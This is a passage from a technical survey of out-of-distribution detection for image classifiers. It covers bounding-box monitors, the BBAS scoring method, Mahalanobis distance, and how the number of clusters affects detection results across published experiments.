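to reach a feature vector $z$ outside it. Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger (2020), in *Into the Unknown*, use almost the same formula, but they measure from the cluster's centre instead of the box's midpoint. They take the smallest value over the clusters of the predicted class and compare it with a threshold. The threshold starts at 1 and rises when a person reports too many false alarms for that class.

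This graded monitor gave more reliable warnings than plain boxes on four of five image collections. On MNIST, 81% of its warnings were correct, compared with 60% for plain boxes, and on CIFAR-10 the figures were 75% and 61%. On traffic signs it did slightly worse, at 67% compared with 70%. Only the graded monitor could adjust its centres and thresholds during the test, which may explain part of its advantage.

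The score depends only on the feature that is furthest out relative to the width of its interval, so a single very narrow interval can decide it. If a feature has the same value throughout a cluster, its interval has a half-width of zero and the formula divides by zero.

### Empty space inside the boxes

A box can contain large regions with no training data. If two features always rise and fall together, the training points lie along a diagonal, and two of the box's four corners are empty. The monitor still accepts inputs that fall in those corners.

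The problem grows quickly with the number of features, because a box in $d$ dimensions has $2^d$ corners. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2022) studied a digit classifier with 40 monitored features in *Prioritizing Corners in OoD Detectors via Symbolic String Manipulation*. Its box has about 1.1 trillion corners, and the 60,000 training images can occupy only a tiny fraction of them. Cheng and colleagues sampled ten points from each of 1,000 empty corners. The classifier gave many of these points high confidence, so neither the monitor nor the classifier's confidence would have flagged them.

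To fix this, they retrained only the layers after the monitored one to assign 10% probability to each digit in the empty corners. The earlier layers stayed the same, so the boxes remained valid, and accuracy on the test images hardly changed. Unlike an ordinary post-hoc detector, this method alters the network.

It is unclear how often real inputs land in such corners. Cheng and colleagues adjusted the pixels of training images to push their features into chosen corners. This worked for some images but was difficult when the corner regions were small.

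The more common remedy is to divide the data into more clusters and draw smaller boxes. In *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021) measure how much space this removes. They draw one box around all the points and divide each side into as many equal intervals as there are points, forming a grid of cells. The clustering coverage is the share of cells that the smaller boxes touch.

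Their example has five points, which clustering divides into a group of three, (0.2, 0.8), (0.1, 1.0) and (0.1, 0.5), and a group of two, (1.0, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.2). The box around all five is $[0.1,1.0]\times[0.2,1.0]$, and a grid divides it into 25 cells. The first group's box touches four cells and the second group's touches three, so the coverage is 7/25, or 0.28. The two smaller boxes fill only 12.5% of the large box's area, but coverage is higher because every cell that a box touches counts in full.

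The grid only measures empty space and plays no part in accepting or rejecting inputs. It also doesn't show how much space is still empty inside the smaller boxes. In the example, the monitor would still accept an input at (0.2, 0.5), an empty corner of the first small box. Low coverage doesn't prove that a monitor is good either, since a box around a single point has no volume.

Wu and colleagues' second change does affect the verdicts. They draw additional boxes around the features of training inputs that the network misclassified. If a new input falls in a box of each kind, the monitor returns "uncertainty" instead of accepting it. Many uncertain verdicts suggest either that the boxes are too large or that the network doesn't separate its correct and incorrect predictions well.

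They tested their monitors on MNIST digits, with pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar inputs. False alarms were rare but misses were common, which they blamed on boxes that were too coarse. With smaller clusters, the monitors caught more of the clothing and, in most cases, no longer gave uncertain verdicts. Wu and colleagues warn, however, that uncertain verdicts can disappear simply because some boxes have shrunk to single points.

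### How BBAS builds its boxes

Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring (BBAS), which Yahiaoui and colleagues published in March 2026, extends the box monitor to convolutional layers and replaces its yes-or-no output with a score. It also uses one set of features to form the clusters and a larger set to build the boxes.

A convolutional layer slides small filters across an image. Each filter produces a channel, which is a grid of numbers recording how strongly the filter responds at each position. Monitoring every number would require a huge number of features, and many of them would change if the object in the picture moved slightly. BBAS reduces each channel to three numbers. If $A_c[h,w]$ is the response of channel $c$ at row $h$ and column $w$, before the ReLU step, and the grid has $H$ rows and $W$ columns, these are

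$$f_c=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w}\mathbb 1\big(A_c[h,w]>0\big),\qquad m_c=\min_{h,w}A_c[h,w],\qquad M_c=\max_{h,w}A_c[h,w].$$

The activation fraction $f_c$ is the share of positions with a positive response, and the other two are the channel's minimum and maximum. A two-by-two channel with responses of −1, −0.3, 0.5 and 2 has an activation fraction of 0.5, a minimum of −1 and a maximum of 2, however the four responses are arranged.

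BBAS scales each layer's list of minima to unit length and does the same with the maxima and the penultimate-layer features. The activation fractions already lie between 0 and 1, so it does not rescale them. It then joins all the lists into one vector, $\phi(x)$, which the boxes bound. For vision transformers, which have no convolutional channels, BBAS uses the last block's output for both clustering and boxes.

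BBAS clusters the training images of each class by their activation fractions alone. The distance between two images is the sum of the absolute differences between their fractions. Agglomerative clustering merges the images using complete linkage, which tends to produce compact clusters. The number of clusters per class is the square root of the number of training images in that class, rounded down. This gives about 70 clusters for a CIFAR-10 class and 22 for a CIFAR-100 class. BBAS then records the smallest value $L_{C,i}$ and the largest value $U_{C,i}$ of every entry $i$ of $\phi$ within each cluster $C$.

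Henzinger and colleagues used the same features for clustering and for boxes. Yahiaoui and colleagues chose the features for each step separately, because clustering works poorly with very many features, while recording a box's limits is simple for any number.

The reason for clustering on activation comes from the linear regions of ReLU networks. Switching one unit on or off adds or removes only a single direction of influence, so the network processes inputs with similar patterns of active units similarly. BBAS clusters on these patterns directly in fully connected networks. For convolutional layers it uses activation fractions, which are a looser substitute because two images can have identical fractions while different positions are active.

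The boxes are quick to build but not especially compact. On CIFAR-100, clustering took 14 seconds and recording the limits took less than 0.1 seconds. The last two convolutional layers of a ResNet-18, with 512 channels each, and the penultimate layer together give 3,584 features. With 22 boxes for each of 100 classes, the detector stores about 16 million numbers, compared with 25.6 million for the nearest-neighbour detector.

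### Counting, measuring and averaging

BBAS has two ways of scoring an input against the boxes of a class $k$. The exceedance count is the number of features outside their range, for whichever of the class's clusters gives the lowest number:

$$S_{\text{count}}(x,k)=\min_{C\in\mathcal C_k}\sum_i \mathbb 1\big(\phi_i(x)\notin[L_{C,i},U_{C,i}]\big).$$

The exceedance distance adds up how far outside they are:

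$$S_{\text{dist}}(x,k)=\min_{C\in\mathcal C_k}\sum_i \max\big(L_{C,i}-\phi_i(x),\ \phi_i(x)-U_{C,i},\ 0\big).$$

Both are zero if the input lies inside at least one box, and the original monitor accepts exactly those inputs. With a graded score, the detector can also accept inputs that fall outside every box on some features. This tolerance is necessary because a CIFAR-100 cluster has only about 23 images on average. By the earlier formula, a new image from the same distribution as such a cluster would fall outside the range on about 8% of its features.

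The basic version of BBAS uses only the score for the predicted class. The averaged version weights the scores for all the classes by the probabilities $p_k(x)$ that the network assigns them:

$$S_{\text{avg}}(x)=\sum_k p_k(x)\,S(x,k).$$

An example with two boxes from the toy network in *Outside the Box* shows how the scores can differ. The network has two monitored features and one box per class. The boxes are $P=[0,0.04]\times[0.27,0.39]$ and $Q=[0.30,0.52]\times[0.45,0.51]$. The new input has features (0.10, 0.50), and the network gives class $P$ a probability of 0.7 and class $Q$ a probability of 0.3.

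| | Box $P$ | Box $Q$ | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceedance on the first feature | 0.06 | 0.20 | |
| Exceedance on the second feature | 0.11 | 0 | |
| Exceedance count | 2 | 1 | 1.7 |
| Exceedance distance | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.179 |

The input is closer to $Q$ by count, because its second feature lies within $Q$'s range, but closer to $P$ by distance, because its two small exceedances from $P$ add up to less than its one large exceedance from $Q$. If both boxes belonged to one class, the nearest cluster would therefore depend on which of the two measures was used. The input is also closer to $Q$ by enlargement factor, since $Q$ would have to grow to only 2.8 times its size to reach the input, while $P$ would have to grow to 4 times. $P$ needs the larger factor because it is so narrow along the first feature that a gap of 0.06 is large by comparison.

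The basic scores here are 2 and 0.17, since the network predicts $P$. Averaging lowers the count to 1.7 and raises the distance to 0.179. In practice, averaging should usually raise the score of an ambiguous input, because the boxes of other classes tend to be further away. It also makes the detector depend partly on softmax confidence again. If the network is almost certain of its prediction, the average barely differs from the basic score, so averaging can't help detect unfamiliar inputs that receive near-total confidence.

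Yahiaoui and colleagues compared the four versions on ResNet classifiers:

| BBAS score (AUROC in %, near-OOD / far-OOD) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count, predicted class | 90.67 / 94.47 | 77.45 / 88.03 | 79.91 / 91.52 | 75.54 / 91.83 |
| Distance, predicted class | 90.70 / 95.15 | 77.34 / 87.26 | 79.93 / 91.35 | 74.31 / 91.20 |
| Count, averaged | 90.74 / 94.50 | 79.96 / 88.65 | 83.58 / 94.83 | 78.60 / 95.11 |
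| Distance, averaged | 90.76 / 95.08 | 80.26 / 87.55 | 84.09 / 95.07 | 77.90 / 95.13 |

Averaging made almost no difference on CIFAR-10, where the network is rarely unsure which class to pick, but added about three to four points on the ImageNet sets. It also cut the count's FPR95 on ImageNet-1K, the share of far-OOD images that the detector accepted, from 34.8% to 22.4%.

The choice between count and distance matters much less. Yahiaoui and colleagues say the distance typically works slightly better when the score uses only the predicted class, but the count had the higher AUROC in five of the eight comparisons.

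Another problem with the distance is that activation fractions probably dominate it. They can be anywhere from 0 to 1, whereas a typical entry in a list of 512 numbers scaled to length one is about 0.04. The count instead gives every feature the same weight.

### Which features should the boxes and clusters use?

Yahiaoui and colleagues built boxes on one kind of feature at a time to find out which features contribute most. They still clustered on activation fractions and used the exceedance count as the score.

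| Features in the boxes (AUROC in %, near-OOD / far-OOD) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Penultimate layer | 90.04 / 92.52 | 79.62 / 83.48 |
| Channel minimum | 90.54 / 94.27 | 77.92 / 86.44 |
| Channel maximum | 89.72 / 93.29 | 75.83 / 87.50 |
| Activation fraction | 90.15 / 95.83 | 72.06 / 87.18 |
| All combined | 90.67 / 94.47 | 77.45 / 88.03 |

On the far-OOD sets for CIFAR-10, activation fractions alone reached 95.83%, against 94.47% for all the features combined. The gap is several times the reported spread of 0.24 points between runs. One likely reason is that the count weights all the features equally and fractions make up fewer than a third of them, so less useful features can weaken the contribution of the fractions. Yahiaoui and colleagues suggest weighting the features as future work.

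Using fractions alone would be risky, however, because they did worst on the near-OOD sets for CIFAR-100, 5.4 points below the combination. The penultimate layer by itself did best there. The combination came first in only two of the four columns, but it was never far behind and had the best overall average, 87.7% compared with 87.3% for the minima alone. It is a sensible default if you don't know what kind of unfamiliar input to expect.

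If the far-OOD images stand out mainly by their activation fractions, a distance score that the fractions dominate should behave somewhat like boxes built on fractions alone. The far-OOD results fit this, since both methods did better than the all-feature count on CIFAR-10 and worse on CIFAR-100. The near-OOD results don't, because switching from count to distance on CIFAR-100 lowered performance by only 0.1 points. Scale can therefore be only part of the explanation.

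The features used for clustering made less difference. Yahiaoui and colleagues built the boxes from the combined features but clustered on minima, maxima, penultimate-layer features or activation fractions. On CIFAR-10, the best and worst choices differed by at most 0.4 points. On CIFAR-100, fractions worked best for far-OOD images (88.03%, against 86.68% for the penultimate layer) but worst for near-OOD images (77.45%, against 78.82%).

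Yahiaoui and colleagues chose fractions as the default partly because of these far-OOD results. They did not use the benchmark's validation data, and the images they used to make this choice also appear in their final comparison with other detectors. Because the differences are so small, the choice can have inflated BBAS's results only slightly.

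## What happens as the number of clusters grows?

Yahiaoui and colleagues divided CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images into about 700 clusters, 70 for each class. Sehwag and colleagues got their best results on the same images with one cluster for all of them. Both choices can work because raising the cluster count K has two opposing effects. More clusters follow the training features more closely, which leaves less empty space inside the region that the detector treats as familiar. But each cluster's summary is then computed from fewer points, so it is a poorer guide to where new familiar inputs will fall.

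### From one summary to one per image

With K = 1, a detector describes all the training features by one mean $\mu_0$ and one covariance matrix $\Sigma_0$, and the OOD score is

$$S(z)=(z-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}(z-\mu_0).$$

Janiak and colleagues call this the marginal Mahalanobis distance. It requires neither class labels nor clustering.

At the other extreme, every training image is its own cluster. A Mahalanobis score with a separate covariance for each cluster is then impossible, because a single point has no usable covariance. The Euclidean score becomes the distance to the nearest training point. Boxes shrink to points, so the exceedance distance adds up the absolute differences from the nearest training image of the predicted class and is also a nearest-neighbour score. The exceedance count becomes useless, because a new input hardly ever matches a stored value exactly, so nearly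 every feature counts as an exceedance whether or not the input is familiar.

The one-cluster score looks crude, but it has a lot in common with scores that use several clusters. For any division of the training data,

$$\Sigma_0=\Sigma+B,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the shared within-cluster covariance and $B$ is the covariance of the cluster means, weighted by cluster size. K means can differ from one another along at most K − 1 directions. Now rescale the feature space so that the within-cluster variance is 1 in every direction. Along any direction at right angles to the differences between the means, all the clusters have the same mean, and the one-cluster score and the shared-covariance score are identical.

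With ten classes and 512 features, the two scores therefore agree along 503 directions and differ along only nine. The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts one score from the other, so it depends only on those nine. If unfamiliar inputs differ from the training data mainly along the other 503, dividing the data by class adds little to a shared-covariance detector.

### How much empty space can clustering remove?

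Suppose the training points lie evenly along the diagonal of a unit square. With one cluster, the bounding box covers the whole square. If $K$ clusters divide the diagonal into equal segments, each box has sides of length $1/K$, and together the boxes cover $1/K$ of the square. With $d$ features the fraction is $K^{1-d}$, so the boxes of ten clusters along the diagonal of a cube cover 1% of its volume.

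Extra clusters help only where there is empty space to remove. If the points fill the square evenly, the saving disappears, because the boxes of four clusters, one in each quarter, together cover almost the whole square.

The same is true of means and covariances. For two equally large, bell-shaped clusters with one feature and a standard deviation of 1, a single summary gives the midpoint between their means a score of 0, as in the earlier two-cluster example. If the means are 6 apart, this score is too low, because the data are about 45 times sparser at the midpoint than at either mean. If the means are only 1 apart, the midpoint is the densest point and should have the lowest score. The density dips between the clusters only when the means are more than two standard deviations apart.

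A single distribution can also be too strict about which inputs count as familiar. *The Hyperspherical Geometry of CLIP Latent Space* (2026) compares a mixture of distributions with a single bell-shaped one on the features of CLIP, a network that matches images with text. The mixture separated familiar from unfamiliar inputs more clearly, especially when the familiar set contained only rare concepts. The single distribution tended to give these valid inputs a low likelihood.

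Tighter clusters have another advantage for box detectors on ReLU networks, whose units switch on at zero. Yahiaoui and colleagues show that if a box spans zero for $n_b$ of its features, the inputs it accepts can produce up to $2^{n_b}$ combinations of units being on or off. Boxes around tight clusters span zero for fewer features, so each box covers inputs that the network processes in similar ways.

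### What do smaller clusters cost?

Consider an idealised case in which a cluster's $n$ members and a new familiar input are all random draws from the same distribution. For boxes, the earlier formula gives the new input an average of 1024/(n + 1) exceedances over 512 features.

For Mahalanobis distance, suppose each cluster is bell-shaped and has its own covariance matrix. The average squared distance of the cluster's own members from their mean is exactly $d$, the number of features, however few members there are. For a new familiar input, the average is

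$$d\,\frac{n+1}{n-d-2},$$

as long as $n$ is greater than $d+2$. The table applies both formulas to 50,000 training images in equal clusters. Its last two rows have about the same cluster sizes as BBAS on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

| Clusters | Images per cluster | Average squared Mahalanobis distance, new familiar input | Average box exceedances, new familiar input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 517 | 0.02 |
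| 10 | 5,000 | 571 | 0.2 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 1,055 | 1 |
| 100 | 500 | undefined | 2 |
| 700 | 71 | undefined | 14 |
| 2,200 | 23 | undefined | 43 |

The Mahalanobis score fails at 100 clusters because a covariance matrix estimated from only 500 images has no inverse, as with the classes of CIFAR-100. The score already has problems at 50 clusters, where the squared distance for a new input of a familiar kind is about twice that for the training images.

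The harm comes from estimation errors that differ between directions. A higher average score does no harm by itself, because the threshold can rise to match and AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If the true variance is 1 in every direction, estimates from 1,000 images with 512 features will range from about 0.08 to 2.9. A deviation along the direction with the smallest estimate then counts about twelve times as much as it should, only because the sample happened to vary little in that direction. Small boxes have a similar problem, since one unusual image can widen an interval a great deal, and without that image the interval can be far too narrow.

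Real clusters also violate the random-sampling assumption. A clustering method groups similar images, so a cluster's recorded ranges can be narrower than those of a random sample from the same region, and new inputs would then exceed them more often. However, the detector compares each input with several boxes and keeps the lowest score, which reduces exceedances. The figures in the table are therefore a guide to how quickly exceedances increase with the number of clusters, not a forecast for any particular detector.

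### Shrinkage, sharing and fewer dimensions

One remedy for a badly estimated covariance matrix is shrinkage, which mixes the sample covariance $S$ with a simpler matrix:

$$\hat\Sigma=(1-\alpha)S+\alpha\bar\lambda I .$$

Here $\bar\lambda$ is the average variance over all directions, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. The widely used Ledoit–Wolf method estimates from the data which $\alpha$ should give the smallest error. If the average variance is 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, a direction with zero estimated variance gets a variance of 0.1, so the matrix has an inverse again.

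Shrinkage also raises variances that really are small. A true variance of 0.001 becomes about 0.1, so deviations along that direction count about a hundredth as much as they should. With $\alpha=1$, every direction has the same variance, and the Mahalanobis score ranks inputs as Euclidean distance does. Strong shrinkage can therefore remove the intended benefit of Mahalanobis scaling.

Sehwag and colleagues used the Ledoit–Wolf method in a version of SSD that has a few examples of the unfamiliar data. This version fits one Gaussian to the familiar data and another to the unfamiliar examples, then scores an input by its distance to the first minus its distance to the second. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and five images from each CIFAR-10 class as the examples, they had only 50 images from which to estimate the second covariance.

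In the reported results, shrinkage raised the AUROC from 69.6% to 77.1%, and adding altered copies of the 50 images raised it to 78.3%. But ordinary SSD, which uses no unfamiliar images, also scores 69.6%. The gain therefore seems to combine the benefits of shrinkage and of having examples, and it doesn't show how much shrinkage would help a detector with many clusters of familiar data.

A detector can also pull each cluster's covariance towards the average covariance of all the clusters instead of towards equal variances, as Linderman and colleagues do. In their test on artificial data with two features and ten clusters, entirely separate covariances worked well only when each cluster had plenty of points. Pulling them towards the average worked much better when points were scarce, and this advantage shrank as the number of points grew.

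Reducing the number of features has limited benefit. Linderman and colleagues compressed 768 ImageNet features into fewer dimensions, where they expected full covariance matrices to do better. Detection with full matrices stopped improving at about 128 dimensions, and the versions that kept only variances did considerably better, especially on near-OOD images. Classification accuracy kept improving until about 256 dimensions, so compressing the features further also made classification less accurate.

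Sharing one covariance across all clusters removes most of the problem, because it is estimated from all 50,000 images and its accuracy hardly depends on K. The cluster means still become less accurate as K grows, but only slowly. If the covariance is known exactly, the expected squared distance of a new familiar input from its cluster's estimated mean is $d(1+1/n)$, where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ is the number of images in the cluster. For 512 features, this is about 513 with 500 images per cluster and 1,024 with one.

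*LE-GDA* (2026) tests a similar case, although its task is classification, not OOD detection. The method classifies images from 16 training examples per class, using class means and a shared covariance. In one experiment, the researchers split each class into as many as 16 groups. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of groups rose, and was 2.10 points lower with 16 groups than with one. At 16 groups, each group would contain a single image, which is the nearest-neighbour extreme. Covariance estimation cannot explain the loss, because the covariance was kept fixed throughout.

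### Why did SSD use a single cluster?

SSD learns its features by contrastive training. The network receives two altered copies of each image, and training pulls their features together while pushing them away from the features of other images. Training uses no labels, so the network gets no signal that two different photographs both show a dog.

Sehwag and colleagues varied the number of k-means clusters and took features from the end of each of the four blocks of a ResNet, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data. AUROC rose with the number of clusters in the first three blocks but fell in the last. The last block gave the best results, so they used it with one cluster in all their later experiments. The final detector reached an AUROC of 90.6% on this pair, the same as a network trained with labels.

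The different trends could come from how the features are arranged in each block, or from errors in estimating the covariance matrices. SSD gives each cluster its own covariance, and a standard ResNet has eight times as many channels in its last block as in its first. If each channel supplies one feature, the last block's covariance has about 64 times as many entries to estimate. Splitting the data among more clusters would then harm the estimates little in the early blocks and much more in the last one. Sehwag and colleagues didn't test a shared covariance, so their experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

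Training with labels sometimes changed the result. More clusters helped for a network trained as an ordinary classifier. For that network, Sehwag and colleagues reported results using either k-means clusters or the true classes, whichever worked better. One cluster still worked best with supervised contrastive training, which pulls together the features of all images with the same label, even though this training is meant to produce a compact group for each class.

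The training objective also affects how well any number of clusters works. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, Mahalanobis scores reached an AUROC of 55.3% on the ordinary classifier's features and 69.6% on the features SSD learned without labels. In another test, Sehwag and colleagues merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five groups or two before training. Existing detectors that depend on labels performed much worse, while SSD was unaffected because it doesn't use labels. Separating only two broad groups requires a network to preserve fewer of the differences within them.

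Making the classes more compact doesn't necessarily help either. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) argues that center loss, a training objective that pulls each class's features towards their mean, harms OOD detection.

### Three training methods compared

In *Is it all a cluster game?*, Sinhamahapatra and colleagues called the success of a single cluster an "odd choice". To examine it, they trained some ResNet-50 networks as ordinary classifiers, others with supervised contrastive training, and others with SimCLR, the unlabelled contrastive method that SSD uses. They measured the clusters in each network's features before using them for detection.

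Their first measure, global separation, compares the distances within a cluster $c$ with the distances to the closest other cluster $c'$:

$$GS_c=\frac{P_{c,c'}-P_{c,c}}{\max(P_{c,c'},P_{c,c})}.$$

$P_{c,c}$ is the set of distances between members of the cluster, and $P_{c,c'}$ is the set of distances from its members to those of the other cluster. Both include only a chosen share of the smallest distances. If the distance is 2 within the cluster and 5 to the other cluster, the separation is 0.6. A negative separation means the other cluster's points are closer than the cluster's own.

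The other measure, purity, applies to clusters found by k-means or a similar method. It is the share of a cluster's images that belong to its most common class. If 490 of a cluster's 500 images are frogs, its purity is 98%.

On CIFAR-10, the classes began with negative separation and moved apart as the two supervised networks trained. Supervised contrastive training separated them faster and further, but the ordinary classifier also produced fairly distinct clusters. With SimCLR, the classes moved apart a little at the start and then hardly changed. All three networks separated cats and dogs poorly, while frogs, automobiles and trucks were often clearly separated. When k-means divided the supervised contrastive features into ten clusters, the clusters were about 90% pure, so they largely matched the classes.

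Sinhamahapatra and colleagues then scored unfamiliar images with one cluster, with the true classes, and with k-means or Gaussian-mixture clusters in steps of five. The effect of K depended on the distance as well as the training method:

| Features and familiar data | Cosine score as K grows | Mahalanobis score as K grows |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised contrastive, CIFAR-10 | improves up to K = 10 | roughly level |
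| SimCLR, CIFAR-10 | improves to slightly beyond K = 10 | best at K = 1, then declines |
| Contrastive methods, CIFAR-100 | keeps improving | generally declines |

The contrast between the columns is good evidence that covariance estimation matters. For a given network and set of k-means clusters, both scores use the same features and groups, but the Mahalanobis score needs a separate covariance for each cluster as well as the means that the cosine score uses. Finer clusters usually help the cosine score but usually don't help the Mahalanobis score. With 2,048 features, dividing the 50,000 training images into more than 24 equal clusters leaves fewer images per cluster than features.

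Sinhamahapatra and colleagues instead suggest that the Mahalanobis score declined on CIFAR-100 because they used fewer clusters than the 100 true classes. But if too few clusters were the problem, the score should have improved as K rose towards 100, as the cosine score did.

The Mahalanobis score stayed roughly level for the supervised networks on CIFAR-10, so covariance estimation doesn't explain everything. Perhaps splitting better-separated clusters helped enough to offset the poorer covariance estimates.

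The best training method also depended on the data and the network size. On CIFAR-10, the contrastive methods reproduced their strong published results, but on CIFAR-100 the ordinary classifier with cosine scores beat every contrastive combination. A smaller ResNet-18 had much lower AUROCs overall, and on that network SimCLR did better than the supervised methods.

### What overlap does to clusters and thresholds

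In a later article for a general audience, Sinhamahapatra and colleagues attribute the pattern to how much the clusters overlap. Supervised training produces distinct clusters, so comparing an input with each one is useful. SimCLR's clusters overlap, and a single summary of all the training features works about as well. Similarly, the two clusters with nearby means in the one-feature example had no gap between them. Splitting such features into clusters excludes no empty space and leaves fewer images for each summary.

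But overlap can't fully explain the SSD result. Supervised contrastive training separated the classes best, yet Sehwag and colleagues found that one cluster worked best with it. One possible reason, based on the decomposition of $\Sigma_0$, is that even when ten classes are far apart, their means differ along at most nine directions, and a single covariance matrix can describe the remaining directions using all 50,000 images.

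When clusters overlap, the usual Mahalanobis score can also rank inputs differently from a mixture model. The Mahalanobis score uses only the closest cluster, while a mixture model adds up the densities of all of them, so a point moderately close to two clusters can have a higher density than a point slightly closer to just one. *Don't Collapse Your Features* presents a theorem that the two methods always rank inputs identically when the clusters share a covariance, but this is true only for one cluster and is an approximation for several.

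Linderman and colleagues show that, apart from a constant, this discrepancy in log density is at most $\log K$. For ten equally large clusters, that is at most 4.6 in squared distance. With 512 normally distributed features, the squared distances of familiar inputs have a standard deviation of about 32, so the discrepancy rarely matters. Overlap between clusters affects a detector mainly by changing how the data is divided, and much less by changing which clusters count towards the score.

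Clusters also differ in radius. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues measured the radius around each cluster's mean that contained 95% of its training images, using cosine distance on the supervised contrastive features. The largest radius was almost 2.5 times the smallest for both the true classes and the k-means clusters. A single distance threshold would probably be too loose for the tight clusters and too strict for the broad ones.

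They therefore tried scoring each input by where its distance fell among those typical of a particular cluster. But a global comparison, which pools the distances from all the clusters, usually did slightly better, and they again attribute this to overlap.

For example, suppose a tight cluster has a radius of 0.10 and an overlapping broad one has a radius of 0.25. An unfamiliar input lies 0.15 from the tight cluster's mean and 0.24 from the broad one's. With a separate threshold for each cluster, the detector accepts the input as a member of the broad cluster. With a global threshold of 0.14, it rejects the input. That threshold would normally also reject many familiar members of the broad cluster, but if the clusters overlap enough, many of those members lie within 0.14 of some other mean.

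Cluster-specific scores are also noisier, because each relies on the distances of a single cluster. They give the same extreme rank to every input beyond all the recorded distances, whether it is just outside the cluster or extremely far away. These problems may also have contributed to the result, although Sinhamahapatra and colleagues didn't test this.

### Sweeps of K from 2025 and 2026

In most recent experiments, performance improves steeply over the first few clusters and then levels off. A clear decline is less common, partly because few experiments keep adding clusters until the clusters are very small.

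*Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity* (Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) reports the steepest rise. Its detector uses Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs), which learn curves that each take a single number as input. Training changes a curve only near the values that occur in the training data. The detector compares a trained KAN with an untrained copy and treats an input as unfamiliar if the curves have hardly changed at its feature values.

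Each curve in the KAN detector's first layer depends on one feature, so the detector, like a bounding box, can miss a new combination of familiar feature values. Canevaro and colleagues demonstrate this with training points arranged in an L shape. A point in the missing corner has familiar horizontal and vertical positions, so a single KAN classifies it as familiar. Splitting the L into two k-means clusters and training a KAN on each solves the problem.

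They then varied the number of clusters for the whole of CIFAR-10, using features from several layers of a ResNet:

| Clusters over all the training data | AUROC, averaged over the OOD sets |
|---|---|
| 1 | 46.08% |
| 5 | 90.39% |
| 10 | 94.12% |
| 20 | 94.10% |
| 30 | 94.05% |

A single KAN did no better than chance. Ten clusters, as many as there are classes, were enough, since adding more changed the results by much less than the variation between runs. Even with 30 clusters, each contains about 1,670 images, so the experiment provides little evidence about tiny clusters. But this detector seems to need few images. Its AUROC was still 93.21% when it was trained on 0.1% of the data, or five images per class. Small clusters may therefore do less harm than usual with KANs.

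BBAS does produce small clusters. Yahiaoui and colleagues found that, with its standard clustering method, using more clusters per class improved detection of both near-OOD and far-OOD images on CIFAR-10. It slightly lowered AUROC on the near-OOD sets for CIFAR-100, which has a tenth as many images per class. They attribute the drop to minima and maxima that are too noisy when a cluster is small, which fits the calculation for boxes. How strongly K matters also depends on the rule for merging clusters.

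Anomaly detection, which often means finding defects in photographs of manufactured products, shows a similar plateau. *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) varies the number of prototypes, or reference vectors for normal appearance, in a defect detector. On MVTec AD, a standard dataset for this task, the image-level AUROC rose from 98.37% with one prototype to 99.55% with four, then stayed between 99.60% and 99.67% from six to sixteen. On VisA, another dataset, it peaked at 98.90% with six and was 98.72% with sixteen. These figures come from single runs, so the small differences on the plateau mean little. A newer version of MVTec AD produced a different pattern.

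*Mixture Prototype Flow Matching for Open-Set Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports a higher optimal number of components for a detector that learns a Gaussian mixture during training. Going from 8 components to 32 raised the score from 0.980 to 0.992 on AITEX (fabric images) and from 0.954 to 0.965 on Hyper-Kvasir (medical images). Using 64 brought no further benefit. The paper suggests that too many components split coherent patterns into redundant pieces.

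Different kinds of object may also need different numbers of clusters. *RADIOlogy* (2026) tried k-means with 8, 32 and 128 clusters on MVTec AD, alone and combined. Results were stable, and combinations generally did slightly better than a single value. The paper suggests this is because a few clusters are enough for hazelnuts, while cables and transistors need more. *Task Agnostic and Post-hoc Unseen Distribution Detection* also combines several values of K.

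Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning with Adaptive Prototype Manifolds for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, instead choose a separate number of prototypes for each class. The existing method they started from learns six for every CIFAR-100 class. Of its 600 prototypes, 55 almost coincided with a prototype from another class, typically between similar classes such as leopard and tiger or rose and tulip. Giving each class its own number of prototypes removed all of these overlaps and lowered the average FPR95 from 33.4% to 30.1%, a better result than they got with any fixed number they tried.

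One of Peng and colleagues' own tests weakens their conclusion that matching the number of prototypes to each class is essential. When they shuffled the chosen numbers between classes at random, FPR95 was 30.8%, which preserved about four-fifths of the improvement. The remaining 0.7 points are less than the reported variation of 1.3 points between runs. AUROC also hardly changed, at 92.5% for six prototypes per class, 92.4% for the shuffled numbers and 92.6% for the matched ones. In these comparisons, the prototypes affect only how the network learns its features, and the Mahalanobis score still uses a single mean for each class. The full method also divides each class's distance by a factor that is larger when the class's prototypes represent it well and lie far from those of other classes. This lowered the average FPR95 slightly further, to 29.3%.

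## Can the number of clusters be chosen without OOD examples?

Choosing the number of clusters, K, by testing which value best detects unfamiliar inputs requires a sample of such inputs, and nobody knows in advance what a detector will meet in use. Choosing K on the test data also inflates the reported result, because a real user would have to choose K without that data.

*Task Agnostic and Post-hoc Unseen Distribution Detection* reports an experiment that gives a rough estimate of how much OOD examples help in choosing the number of clusters, K. Dua, Yang and colleagues trained a network on one CIFAR-10 class at a time, treated the other nine classes as unfamiliar, and computed Mahalanobis scores with one to four clusters. One cluster worked best for deer, dogs, frogs and horses, two for ships and trucks, three for aeroplanes, automobiles and birds, and four for cats. The best fixed choice,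 K = 3, gave an average AUROC of 62.9%. Picking the best K for each class would raise the average to 64.0%, but this 1.1-point gain requires seeing the test results first.

Tuning the number of clusters on OOD examples is common. The cluster counts for NNK-Means and SSD were both chosen using results on unfamiliar inputs, and for SSD those inputs came from CIFAR-100, which was also one of its test sets. *MetaOOD* (2024) points out that a detector has to be selected using ID data alone, and that most existing selection methods rely on trial and error or rules of thumb.

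### Stopping when the k-means error levels off

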